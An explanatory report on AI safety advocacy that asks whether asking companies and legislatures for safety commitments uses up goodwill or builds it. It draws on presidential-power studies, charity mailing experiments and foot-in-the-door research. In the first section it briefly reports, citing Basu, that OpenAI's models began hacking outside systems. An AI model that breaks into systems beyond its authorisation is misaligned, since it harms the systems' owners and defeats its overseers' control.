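# Do requests for safety commitments use up goodwill or build it?

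## What does it mean to spend goodwill on a safety request?

A safety request is a request for a company or government to take on a specific safety obligation, whether voluntary or legal. In artificial intelligence, these requests range from publishing a safety policy to halting the training of new models. The people who make them often ration them because they think a company or legislature has limited goodwill, meaning willingness to help, and that each request spends some of it, so a small request now leaves less for a large one later.

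Other people in the same field believe nearly the reverse, that a first yes makes a second one easier to get. A separate dispute is whether a voluntary pledge helps lead to a law or takes its place. People tend to confuse the two disputes, but a company could stay friendly through ten requests, agree to all ten, and then cite its pledges as proof that no law is needed. The requests would have left binding rules further off without using up the company's goodwill.

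### The parties and what they ask for

Advocates, meaning campaign groups and research organisations that want AI developers to run fewer risks, make many of the public requests. Officials and people inside the companies make them too. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) recounted a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Companies usually receive requests, but they also make them. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) reviewed recent public statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on how governments should regulate the most advanced AI, at a time when employees, researchers and governments were also calling for regulation. All of these groups make requests of legislatures,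 which can respond by passing laws.

Safety requests differ greatly in how much a developer would have to give up. One of the less demanding is to publish a frontier safety framework, which is the developer's account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Letting outsiders test a model before release takes staff time and can delay a launch. Accepting an outside auditor means opening the company's own controls to inspection. Halting or even slowing training would be the most demanding. Team Human, a public movement whose launch Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) covered in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, wants an international agreement to slow AI down. Several heads of leading companies said in September 2026 that development needed to slow. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) listed the obstacles to a joint slowdown: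 competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and pushback from President Trump.

A **voluntary commitment**, or pledge, is a public promise that no law enforces. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord whose terms include an independent outside check of each developer's safety controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it.

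A **binding rule** is an obligation that a court or regulator can enforce. Thirteen days before the accord, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to ask for binding rules. It wanted government-set safety standards and mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). The accord also includes an outside audit, but only as a promise, while the coalition's proposal would make skipping it illegal.

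**Goodwill** is a party's willingness to listen to and help whoever is asking, beyond what its own interest requires. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asks companies for this kind of help. It advertises access to leading models before their release and "privileged access" to how companies develop them, but it has to rely on the companies to cooperate. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, pointed out this weakness in July 2026 and wanted a regulator with the power to compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The companies presumably cooperate partly out of self-interest, since they get expert testing in return. Only the rest of their cooperation is goodwill, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of it there is.

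**Political capital** is the trust, favours, reputation and attention that an actor can use to get others to support something they otherwise wouldn't. A Republican senator who took up the ARI coalition's request would need a lot of it, because the senator would be asking colleagues to go against Trump, who opposes federal AI legislation.

Goodwill is held by the party being asked and directed at a particular asker, while political capital belongs to whoever uses it. An asker can have either without the other. For example, a company's safety team may like and trust a researcher who has no political capital in the Senate. A company's goodwill is the goodwill of certain people who work there, and they can change jobs or lose an argument with the finance department.

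Some requests don't rely on goodwill. In October 2026, the group Guardrails Action warned candidates for office that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). A candidate who commits for fear of losing votes is acting from self-interest, and may like the group less afterwards.

### Three accounts of the second request

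On the *stock account*, the party asked has a limited supply of willingness, and every request uses some of it up. People in politics have long made a similar comparison to a bank account. The Hill's column *How Trump misspent his political capital* finds "some truth" in it, at least in Washington, where a newly elected president has more leverage over his own party than he will have again. AI safety advocates have reasoned similarly about which issues to raise. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a long-standing worry among them that taking up the public's everyday concerns about AI would leave less room for catastrophic risk, and might push it out of legislation altogether.

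If requests draw on a limited supply of goodwill, a second request has a worse chance than it would have had on its own, even when the first went well. How much worse depends on details that people who use the metaphor rarely specify. If the supply refills, waiting helps. If every request uses up the same amount of goodwill regardless of its size, an advocate should combine everything into one large request, but if larger requests use up more, combining them gains nothing.

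The *growth account* is the view that goodwill rises when the party asked agrees and the result turns out well. Talking Points Memo's *Non-Linear* (2010), a blog post from the week Barack Obama signed his health care law, states it most briefly: "Big fights and wins don't deplete political capital; they create it." Something like this may have happened with the British testers. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, they found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release. A company with that experience has a reason to let the testers in again. On this account, a second request is therefore more likely to be granted if the first went well, and less likely if the first was refused or everybody came to regret agreeing to it.

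On the *interests account*, a request's success depends on how much it demands of the company, whose interests it serves and how much outside pressure supports it, so there is no stock of goodwill worth tracking. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on AI governance, contains a version of this argument: most best practices in AI safety are basic ideas that have been available from the start, but companies do not adopt them under present competitive pressure, so they will have to be enforced. Even a company's enthusiasm for safety can fit this account. Experts interviewed for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols.

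Here a second request is as likely to succeed as if the first had never been made, unless the first changed the cost of agreeing. A company that has already hired an auditor to honour one pledge will find a second audit cheaper, so it would agree to it more readily without liking the asker any better.

If Congress now asked the six signatories of the White House accord to accept legally binding audits, the stock account predicts that they would be less willing to agree because they have just given something to the White House. On the growth account, they would mind a legal duty less if the voluntary audits caught real problems without being too burdensome. On the interests account, their response would depend on how much more burdensome a legal duty would be than a promise, and on whether the next incident or lawsuit made refusal even more damaging. Participants already disagreed about whether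 the accord was enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated its goal as achieved, as Basu reported. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, pointed to a passage in the accord allowing that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

The accounts also imply conflicting strategies for an advocate who wants a published framework, an outside audit and a slowdown. If goodwill is a fixed stock, the advocate should skip the framework and start with whichever request matters most. If requests can build goodwill, the advocate should start with the framework, because it is the most likely to succeed. If interests decide everything, the order hardly matters, and the advocate would do better to work on changing the consequences of refusal.

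### An illustrative model

A little arithmetic shows how the accounts are related. The numbers are made up for illustration and estimate nothing about any real company. Let a request cost *c* units of goodwill simply because someone made it. If it succeeds, which happens with probability *p*, goodwill rises by *g*. If it fails, goodwill falls by a further *l*. The expected change is then

−*c* + *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*

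Setting this to zero and solving for *p* gives the break-even chance of success, (*c* + *l*)/(*g* + *l*). On average, a request adds goodwill if its chance of success is above that value and uses it up if the chance is below.

If *c* = 1, *g* = 3 and *l* = 1, the break-even chance of success is (1 + 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5. A request with a 70% chance of success changes goodwill by −1 + 2.1 − 0.3 on average, a gain of 0.8. With a 30% chance, the change is −1 + 0.9 − 0.7, a loss of 0.8. Whether an advocate gains or loses goodwill with a company can therefore vary from one request to the next.

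Each account amounts to a different choice of values:

| Account | *c* | *g* | *l* | Expected change at *p* = 0.7 | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.3 | None: every request loses goodwill |
| Growth | 1 | 3 | 1 | +0.8 | 0.5 |
| Interests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None: goodwill never changes |

Much of the dispute between the stock and growth accounts is about whether *g* is larger than *c*. If it is not, even a request certain to succeed does not increase goodwill.

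A small organisation can also run out of goodwill even when requests build it on average. In the worked example, the 70% request gains 0.8 units on average, but a success adds 2 units and a failure removes 2. An advocate who starts with only 2 units and makes that request has a 30% chance of ending with none, so caution can make sense even where the growth account is true.

The model has only one audience, whereas real requests have several. A commenter on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, an essay on AI governance, argued that advocates had some success with the Biden administration and that this alone created lasting Republican opposition. If that one person's reading is right, gaining with one party meant losing with the other, and no single value of *g* can describe that. The model also treats *p* as given, although on both the stock and growth accounts the chance of success should depend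 on how much goodwill is left. It has only one asker, but in practice a clumsy request from one group may keep another group from getting a meeting. It leaves out time, so goodwill can't recover, or disappear when an election or a resignation replaces the people who held it. Finally, it treats success as all or nothing, which describes signing a commitment better than it describes what a company does afterwards.

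Judging a request only by its effect on goodwill leaves out, most importantly, safety, which is the reason to ask a company for an audit. A request can be worth making even if it loses goodwill, as long as the resulting obligation is valuable enough. If the obligation requires little of the company, the request can be a waste of time even though it builds goodwill.

### Telling the accounts apart

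A single case seldom shows which account is right. Continued access for the British testers fits both the growth account and the interests account, because free expert testing is useful to a developer whatever it thinks of the testers. A proper test would compare parties that face the same request, with the same burden and the same pressure to agree, and differ only in the requests they received before. Psychologists can do this with individuals by randomly choosing who gets an earlier request, but nobody can do it with the signatories of the White House accord.

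Researchers often summarize such experiments with a correlation, *r*, between receiving the earlier request and agreeing to the later one. Rosenthal (1982), in *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect*, showed how to read *r* as the difference between two success rates centered on 50%. An *r* of 0.32 corresponds to 66% against 34%, and an *r* of 0.10 to 55% against 45%. The conversion is exact when the two groups are the same size and half of all participants agree. Trafimow (2015), in *The intelligibility of r or r² as an effect size statistic*, advised against it when the frequencies are extremely unequal. For example, if only 5% of participants agree overall, an *r* of 0.10 between equal-sized groups means a gap of about 4 percentage points instead of 10.

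## Is political capital a fixed stock that each request draws down?

The idea of political capital as a shrinking balance comes mostly from studies of American presidents. In *Presidential Power* (1960), Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had worked in Harry Truman's White House, argued that presidents can command very little and have to persuade. Their success depends partly on what he called professional reputation, which is what legislators and officials have learned, by watching a president, to expect from him if they help or refuse. In January 1957, on the day Dwight Eisenhower sent his budget to Congress, his Treasury secretary warned reporters that spending at such levels would end in a depression. Eisenhower then said that if Congress could find cuts, it had a duty to make them. Neustadt thought the episode did real damage to Eisenhower's reputation, because people in Washington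 learned that he might not stand behind his own requests. On this view, a president can lose a lot of capital over a single request, and how he handles it matters more than how many he made before.

Paul Light came closer to describing a running balance. For *The President's Agenda* (1982), he interviewed more than a hundred White House staff members and followed the domestic programmes of presidents from Kennedy to Carter. In his account, capital consists mainly of the party's seats in Congress, public approval and the size of the election victory. It shrinks over the term, which he called the cycle of decreasing influence. Presidents and their staff also improve with practice, so they have the most capital when they know least about how to use it. Light advised presidents to send proposals early.

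In *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970), John Mueller had already proposed that approval declines because a president's decisions keep angering one group or another, and over the years these groups add up to a "coalition of minorities". This is a depletion theory in nearly pure form. Eisenhower did not fit it, because his approval did not decline in this way. Samuel Kernell argued in *Explaining Presidential Popularity* (1978) that the passage of time explained little after accounting for wars, prices and other events. Later quantitative work does support the idea of a honeymoon. Casey Dominguez found in *Is It a Honeymoon?* (2005) that presidents did better with Congress in their first hundred days than later.

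A presidential honeymoon is weak evidence that requests use up political capital. Requests accumulate as time passes, so either could explain a falling success rate. Much of what Light counted as capital also disappears whether or not anyone asks for anything, because the president's party loses House seats at nearly every midterm election. If capital is lost over time anyway, saving it is a mistake, and the presidential research gives advocates a reason to make requests early in a term rather than hold them back.

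### Four things that could run out

People who say that a request costs political capital may have quite different losses in mind.

Owed favours are the kind of political capital most like money, because each can be used only once. A senator who votes for a colleague's dam can expect one vote in return, and then has to do another favour before asking again. Campaign groups control no votes in Congress, so they are owed few such favours, though a friendly legislator may call in some on their behalf.

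Time and attention are also limited, but they renew. A committee can hold only so many hearings in a session, and staff have even less time. Advocates who lobbied Congress on AI for two years estimate that the average staffer can spare 20 to 30 minutes a year. Two groups that want the same staffer's time in the same month therefore compete for it. The staffer has another half-hour the next year, though, and unused minutes don't carry over.

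Edwin Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, proposed that members of a group earn credit by being competent and by conforming, and use it up when they deviate. In his account, how much credit they lose depends on how odd the group finds a proposal. Ten ordinary requests might therefore use up no credit and one strange request a great deal, and an advocate who turns out to be right can earn the credit back.

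Requests may hurt allies most, because agreeing exposes them to attack. In *One Vote Out of Step?*, Brendan Nyhan, Eric McGhee and colleagues (2012) found that voting for Barack Obama's health care law hurt House Democrats in the 2010 midterm elections, apparently because constituents then saw them as more liberal. Their simulations suggested that the party may have lost its majority because of the law. The blog post, written in the week Obama signed the law, held that big wins create capital, but this win hurt the party's members in marginal seats.

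In *The Flood*, a 2026 essay on AI safety money in American politics, Leicht sees a similar danger for politicians who take up AI. In a Democratic primary in New York, the pro-safety network Public First spent heavily to support Alex Bores, and the industry-backed Leading the Future spent heavily to oppose him. Bores lost. Leicht thinks fights like this encourage congressional leaders to tell members to take no stand on AI. If so, the capital is lost because opponents can make an example of any politician who says yes, and the next candidate would fear the same treatment even if the first request to them were polite.

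### What happens when charities ask again

Historical cases cannot separate the effect of a request from everything else that happened that year. Economists and marketing researchers have run controlled experiments, but on charity donors. They tested whether repeated requests make people less willing to help or lead them to actively avoid the asker, which this report calls **request fatigue**.

*The hidden costs of nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2016) reports an experiment with 17,391 past donors to the Danish charity DanChurchAid. Everyone got an e-mail asking for a donation within ten days. A week later, a random half got a reminder unless they had already given or unsubscribed. The reminder raised the share who gave from 0.35% to 0.53% (16 more donors) and the share who left the mailing list from 2.1% to 3.7% (132 more departures). Chance could plausibly explain the rise in giving, but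 not the rise in departures.

The charity literally used up its access to the people who left, because it could no longer e-mail them at that address. But the reminder drove away fewer people than the first e-mail, about another 1.5% of recipients compared with 2.1%. This may be partly because people who hate such e-mails leave early. Two years later, when donors had been getting about one e-mail a month, only 0.49% left after an ordinary one.

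That figure comes from a second experiment, with some 43,000 donors, in which Damgaard and Gravert told a random third that they would receive only one e-mail in the next three months. Departures in that group fell to 0.30%, and the promise had no effect on giving. But when the next e-mail came four weeks later, departures were slightly higher in that group than in the group on the ordinary schedule, a difference that may have been chance. Over the two mailings, 141 people left the ordinary group and 134 left the group promised fewer e-mails. Asking less often seems to have delayed departures more than it prevented them.

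Damgaard and Gravert also estimated that lost subscribers cost the charity 0.62 kroner per person per month, but the standard error was more than three times as large, so the true figure could be zero. If the estimate is right and future gifts are discounted at 10% a year, an e-mail still earned the charity about one krone ($0.18) per person contacted.

People avoid requests in person too. In *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) placed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main doors of a supermarket near Boston for four days in December 2009. Some ringers stayed silent and avoided eye contact, while others greeted shoppers and asked them to give. With a ringer at only one door, asking aloud raised donations by 69% but cut traffic through that door by about a third. Shoppers hardly avoided the silent ringer. The researchers had overlooked a third door by the recycling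 area, so they inferred its use from missing traffic at the other two. They returned in 2013 to count shoppers with nobody collecting, and the new counts made it unlikely that quiet times of day explained the drop in traffic.

*Fair Weather Avoidance* (Trachtman, Steinkruger and colleagues, 2014) describes a replication in Anchorage, Alaska, in which young men sold one-dollar pins for a little-known kidney charity. On ordinary days, the seller's presence raised the share of shoppers using the other door from 48.8% to 53.8%. This means roughly one in ten of those who would have passed the seller avoided him, compared with a third in Boston. On a day when the temperature was about 0°F (−18°C), this avoidance almost disappeared. People seem to dislike being asked, but many don't dislike it enough to walk far in the cold.

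Both supermarket teams found that people will go out of their way to avoid a request they can see coming. Neither team varied how often a shopper had heard the request before, so their results don't show whether each request makes the next one less welcome.

A Dutch experiment comes closer to that question. In the last week of March 2007, five large charities sent extra letters to randomly chosen past donors, so some received up to three times as many as usual that month. A sixth charity had pulled out because it thought the increase was too large. Three weeks later, van Diepen, Donkers and Franses (2009), in *Does Irritation Induced by Charitable Direct Mailings Reduce Donations?*, surveyed some of the donors and then tracked their donations for four months. Of 1,002 respondents, 81% were at least somewhat irritated by charity mail, and the extra letters irritated them further. Yet the more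 irritated people did not give measurably less. The best estimate was that the irritation from one extra letter cost the five charities less than 4 cents in total, while the letter brought in about €1.80.

The same researchers had earlier found the opposite. Van Diepen, Donkers and Franses (2006) surveyed 213 people for *Irritation Due to Direct Mailings from Charities* and concluded that too many letters cause irritation, which reduces annual donations. The later study deserves more weight because it varied the number of letters at random and took donations from the charities' own records.

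An extra letter can cost a charity money in ways other than irritating donors. Donkers, van Diepen and Franses (2010) used the full sample from the same experiment in *Do Charities Get More when They Ask More Often?* and found that each extra letter raised €1.81 but reduced what later letters brought in by €1.21, about two-thirds of the gain. This loss fell on the charity that sent the extra letter. Another charity whose letter arrived in the same week lost about 10 cents on that letter, but the other charities had no detectable loss over the following five months.

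So asking again did draw something down, but probably not goodwill, since the irritation mattered so little. Donkers and colleagues suggest that donors may keep a separate mental account for each charity. Someone who plans to give one charity about €30 a year and sends €10 in March has less left for it in June, but may like it just as much.

Some safety requests do draw on a fixed stock. A company that lends a testing institute two engineers for a month may have none to spare the month after. Most requests are different, because publishing a safety framework in March doesn't use up anything the company would need to meet another request in June. The donors were also answering form letters, with a few euros at stake, from organisations whose staff they would never meet, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a chief executive or a Senate office reacts to a third visit from the same person.

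### Capital that grows with use

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly work with legislators who already agree with them, and help them by supplying research, draft text and political intelligence. If they are right, a good request can increase an office's capacity. The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that closed in 2025, held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. That is a small number for 400 meetings, but an office that has taken useful edits from a group has some reason to send it the next draft.

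Contacts also lapse when nobody uses them. In *Bridge Decay*, Ronald Burt (2002) followed bankers' working relationships over four years and found that about nine in ten ties between otherwise separate groups were gone a year later. An advocate's tie to a company or a legislator's office is usually of this kind. Some contacts end even when an advocate maintains them. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Their clients had evidently been paying for access to the senator. A group that holds back requests to preserve its standing with a senator may lose that standing when the senator leaves office.

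Advocates may also ration requests because they expect too many refusals. In *If You Need Help, Just Ask* (2008), Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake had people predict how many strangers they would need to approach to get five questionnaires filled in. They guessed about 20 and needed about 10. Requesters focused on the trouble they were causing and overlooked how awkward it is to refuse someone face to face.

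In a follow-up, *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, Daniel Newark, Flynn and Bohns (2014) found that people who had been turned down expected the same person to refuse again, and underestimated how often that person would agree to another request of similar size. Those who had refused once felt uncomfortable about refusing again. If that held for companies, a company that refused one request would often be more likely to agree to the next.

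There are good reasons to doubt that this finding applies to requests for safety commitments. The strangers agreed to small favours on the spot, whereas a company can pass a request to its lawyers, who can refuse without embarrassment. The effect may not hold for written requests either. *Ask in Person* (2017), by Mahdi Roghanizad and Bohns, found that people who made requests by e-mail overestimated how many strangers would agree. Agreeing out of embarrassment is also not a sign of goodwill. The Boston shoppers who took the other door may have been avoiding the same awkwardness, and an official who says yes in a meeting because refusing felt rude may well decline the next meeting.

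### The argument among AI safety advocates

The best-known statement of the depletion view in effective altruism is a 2014 post by Peter Hurford (now Peter Wildeford), *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it has funded much AI safety work. Hurford argued that people take someone less seriously with each unusual view, so anyone with several should choose which to push and be conventional about the rest. Hurford also warned that the evidence for this was not very strong. The post's title describes a fixed allowance, whereas in Hollander's theory a person can earn more.

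This worry takes several forms in AI policy. Some advocates stress that legislators use up scarce political capital when they oppose rich AI companies with famous chief executives. Some funders have feared that a weak advocacy group will get a meeting that would otherwise have gone to a better one. Around ten civil-society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, sent a joint letter to an international consultation without naming any specific risk. They worried that an official who disagreed about one risk would stop reading. One group they had invited to sign refused and sent its own submission specifying the risks.

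That letter shows what organisations can lose by rationing their requests. They stayed on good terms with officials but gave up the chance to tell them what they were worried about. If officials never hear the concern, it is hard to see how the preserved goodwill would help later.

Leicht told Transformer that the movement's strongest assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, replied that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that whoever takes part will shape the law. McCoy thinks the movement never had enough power to ration and has to get it from people worried about jobs, children and surveillance.

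They disagree over timing as well as credibility. In 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a draft bill that would have made a version of the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law. In exchange, it would have overridden many state AI laws (federal preemption). Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups behind the September letter to Senate leaders, rejected the deal and ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the campaigners believe that public concern is rising and that a better deal will come. Leicht doubts that the bill would have passed anyway, but he objects that the next politician with an unorthodox idea about AI safety will now expect an attack advertisement for it.

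Both sides could be right, since growing public concern does not protect a particular legislator from attack. Leicht worries about exhausting politicians' patience, but he does not recommend fewer requests. He wants more organisations with different politics, so that opponents cannot portray the cause as the work of one small network.

The advocates who argued in 2026 that political will is the bottleneck are the firmest in rejecting the idea that political capital is a fixed stock. They think political will can be created, mainly by talking to more policymakers more often. By their count, 39 members of Congress, 18 of them Republicans, had spoken publicly about loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) by the middle of 2026, up from a handful in early 2023. That growth is evidence against a fixed stock. It is weaker evidence that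 advocacy creates political will, because AI models also became far more capable over those three years and would have drawn attention anyway. Also, a member who mentions a risk in public doesn't necessarily support any rule against it.

Their case for repetition rests partly on experiments by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation shifted voters' attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, equivalent to an *r* of about 0.04, or 52% against 48% on the conversion described earlier. If a good conversation moves people so little, one meeting with a minister's adviser will rarely be enough. But the experiments do not show that a tenth conversation adds as much as the first, or that an adviser would agree to that many meetings.

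Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, takes a position between these camps. She recommends trying to raise political interest while also making proposals that work at the current level of interest because they serve other goals, such as preparing for cyberattacks on infrastructure. She also recommends having other proposals ready for when interest returns. Her example of lost interest is a series of international summits. The one Britain hosted in November 2023 had "safety" in its name. By the Paris summit in early 2025, "action" had replaced it, and US Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had not come to discuss AI safety. She attributes the shift to causes such as new governments, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI. Safety advocates who had held back requests in 2023 to preserve governments' goodwill would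 have gained little from it by the time of the Paris summit.

### The scarce resource

The time of the few members who care, and their willingness to be attacked, will probably run short first in a legislature. The 39 members who had spoken publicly by mid-2026 made up about 7% of Congress, so most ambitious AI safety bills will go to the same few offices for sponsorship. An office drafting one bill cannot give full attention to another that month. This limit is a reason for groups to agree on what they want from a given office before a given deadline, but not to hold back a request for years, because unused staff time does not carry over and the members may lose their seats.

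Legislators' willingness to be attacked recovers more slowly, if at all. A member who has just survived an expensive primary over AI may refuse even a small request from people he likes. Advocates can reduce the risk by finding sponsors in both parties or in safe seats, and they can increase it by running advertisements against legislators who offered half of what they wanted. Staying quiet does little to reduce it, because industry groups will keep spending against candidates they oppose.

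Inside a company, the nearest equivalent to political capital is the standing of the employees who argue for safety. Outsiders may infer from a friendly policy team that the company has plenty of goodwill left, while the team is using up favours with product managers to get each request approved. Those employees are better placed than any outsider to know whether another request would help them or be one too many, so advocates would do well to ask them.

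## Does agreeing to a small request lead people to agree to a larger one?

The charities that wrote to their donors again were repeating the same request. Advocates more often plan to ask a company for something easy, such as a published safety policy, and then for something harder once it has agreed. Psychologists call this the **foot-in-the-door** technique, in which the small request is meant to make the later, larger one more likely to succeed. They have tested it since the 1960s with telephone surveys, petitions and lapel badges. The people in these experiments answered for themselves and not for an organisation, so the results are better evidence about how an official or a manager would respond than about how a government or a company would.

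### The soap survey and the road-safety sign

*Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, describes the first two experiments on this question. For one, the researchers picked 156 housewives in Palo Alto, California, at random from the telephone directory. They completed the calls with 144 of them, 36 in each of four groups. Every woman eventually got the same large request, in which a caller from a "California Consumers' Group" asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in her home counting and classifying her household products.

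The caller had phoned three of the groups three days earlier. He had asked the women in one group to answer some questions about the soap they used, and interviewed those who agreed. He had asked another group for the same interview, but told the women who agreed that he was only lining people up and would call if he needed them. To a third group he had described the organisation and its survey without asking for anything. The remaining 36 women got no earlier call.

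In the other experiment, the large request was to put up a sign about safe driving in the front yard for a week or more. The sign was huge and badly lettered, and would have hidden much of the house. Two weeks earlier, a different person had asked most of the residents for a small favour, either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition. The cause was either safe driving or keeping California beautiful.

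| Large request | Earlier contact | People | Agreed to the large request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household inventory | Soap interview | 36 | 52.8% |
| Household inventory | Request for an interview that never took place | 36 | 33.3% |
| Household inventory | Description of the survey, no request | 36 | 27.8% |
| Household inventory | None | 36 | 22.2% |
| Road-safety sign | Small road-safety sign | 25 | 76.0% |
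| Road-safety sign | Road-safety petition | 23 | 47.8% |
| Road-safety sign | Small "Keep California Beautiful" sign | 21 | 47.6% |
| Road-safety sign | "Keep California Beautiful" petition | 19 | 47.4% |
| Road-safety sign | None | 24 | 16.7% |

In the inventory experiment, 8 women agreed without any earlier call. Ten agreed in the group that had heard about the survey beforehand, and 12 in the group that had agreed to an interview that never came, but these differences could easily be chance in groups of this size. Among the women whom the caller had asked for a real interview, 19 agreed. If anything similar holds for companies, a pledge they have signed but not yet acted on is closer to the interview that never came than to the real one.

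The sign experiment is more relevant to goodwill, because a stranger made the second request and behaved as if he had no connection with the earlier visitor. The residents can't have agreed out of warmth towards someone they had never met. On the growth account, a company agrees again because its dealings with the asker went well, but in Palo Alto the effect of the first request carried over without any such relationship. If companies behaved like those residents, a small commitment won by one advocacy group would also help its rivals.

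Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of the paper for psychology teachers, points out that the published rates include people who refused the small request. Textbooks often describe the experiments as though everyone had agreed to it. About a third of the women refused the soap interview, and none of them later agreed to the inventory, so the 19 who did must have come from about 24 who had said yes to the interview, a success rate of roughly 80%. That rate isn't comparable with the 22% in the group without an earlier call, because the 24 had already shown that they were more willing to help than average. An advocate deciding whether to start small needs the rate among everyone asked, since nobody knows in advance who will refuse.

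In the sign experiment, Freedman and Fraser assigned whole blocks to each condition. Neighbours tend to resemble each other and may have talked about the sign, so the 112 residents provide less evidence than 112 unconnected people would have. The three middle groups had about 20 people each, so their near-identical rates of 47% to 48% are partly luck.

### Why one yes might lead to another

Freedman and Fraser thought that people who agree to a small request without pressure start to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things. Daryl Bem later developed the idea into self-perception theory, which holds that people sometimes work out their own attitudes as an observer would, by looking at what they did and asking why. A resident who has put up a small sign, and sees no outside reason for it such as money or a threat, concludes that she must care about road safety. Agreeing to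 the large sign when the next visitor asks then fits her new view of herself.

Seymour Uranowitz tested part of this in *Helping and Self-Attributions* (1975). A man asked women in supermarkets to watch his shopping for a few minutes. He told some that he had lost his wallet, a good reason to help, and others that he had lost a dollar, a weaker one. Shortly afterwards, each woman saw another person drop a parcel. Of the women who had helped over the dollar, 80% told the person about the parcel, compared with 45% of those who had helped over the wallet and 35% of those who had not been asked for anything. The women who had helped over the dollar had less of an outside explanation for helping, so the result fits Bem's theory.

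Consistency is a different explanation from self-perception, though people often confuse the two. In this explanation, people already know what they think and dislike contradicting what they have said or done. In *Consistency-Based Compliance*, Nancy Eisenberg, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1987) tested the age at which this begins. They gave children coupons for toys and asked them to give one up for poor children. A day or two later, each child could either play or sort coloured paper for children in hospital. The earlier request made no difference to children aged five and six, but a clear difference to those aged ten and eleven. The researchers reasoned that younger children do not yet expect their own behaviour to be consistent.

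The same result would fit a simpler idea from Robert Rittle's *Changes in Helping Behavior* (1981). Rittle arranged for people in a waiting room to meet a child struggling with a vending machine. The people who helped did not rate themselves as much more altruistic afterwards, but they thought it less likely that helping a stranger would lead to trouble. On this explanation, people learn from agreeing once that agreeing is safe. Critics objected that the experiment was a poor test of the foot-in-the-door technique because most of Rittle's participants had helped without being asked. Still, his explanation may be the most plausible of the three for safety requests, because a company that fears an outside audit would leak its secrets can find out from a small audit whether it does.

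In *The Foot-in-the-Door Compliance Procedure* (1999), Jerry Burger reviewed these explanations and added others. According to commitment theory, an act binds a person more when it is free, public and hard to undo. Reactance is the urge to resist when someone seems to be taking away one's freedom, so a second request may annoy people who feel they have done their part. Through conformity, people are more likely to agree to the second request if they hear that most others agreed to the first, and less likely if they hear that most refused. Burger argued that a small request can set off several of these processes at once. The outcome depends on which are strongest, so it can vary.

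### When the technique fails or backfires

Paying people for agreeing to the small request is the best-known way to undermine the effect. In *Undermining Effects of the Foot-in-the-Door Technique with Extrinsic Rewards* (1979), Miron Zuckerman, Michele Lazzaro and Diane Waldgeir telephoned people and asked for a five-minute interview about pedestrian safety, offering half of them $1.50. Two days later, another caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. The agreement rate was 64.3% among people who had given the short interview unpaid, 33.3% among those who had been paid, and 45% among people who had received no earlier call. Self-perception theory predicts that payment will remove the effect, because people can attribute their first yes to the money. It does not obviously predict a rate below 45%, which may be due to chance or to people having come to expect a fee.

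Refusing a first request can also make people less likely to agree to a second. The women who refused the soap interview never agreed to the inventory, but they may have been people who refuse most things. Mark Snyder and Michael Cunningham avoided this problem in *To comply or not comply* (1975) by choosing first requests that nearly everybody would accept or nearly everybody would refuse. They asked some people to answer eight questions by telephone and others to answer 50. A caller from a different organisation then asked both groups, and people who had received no earlier request, to answer 30 questions. About half agreed after the eight-question request, a third with no earlier request, and just over a fifth after the 50-question request. Almost anyone would have refused 50 questions, so the low rate in that group seems to be an effect of refusing, not a sign that its members were unusually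 unhelpful. The door-in-the-face technique differs because the same person, not a new organisation, makes the second, smaller request.

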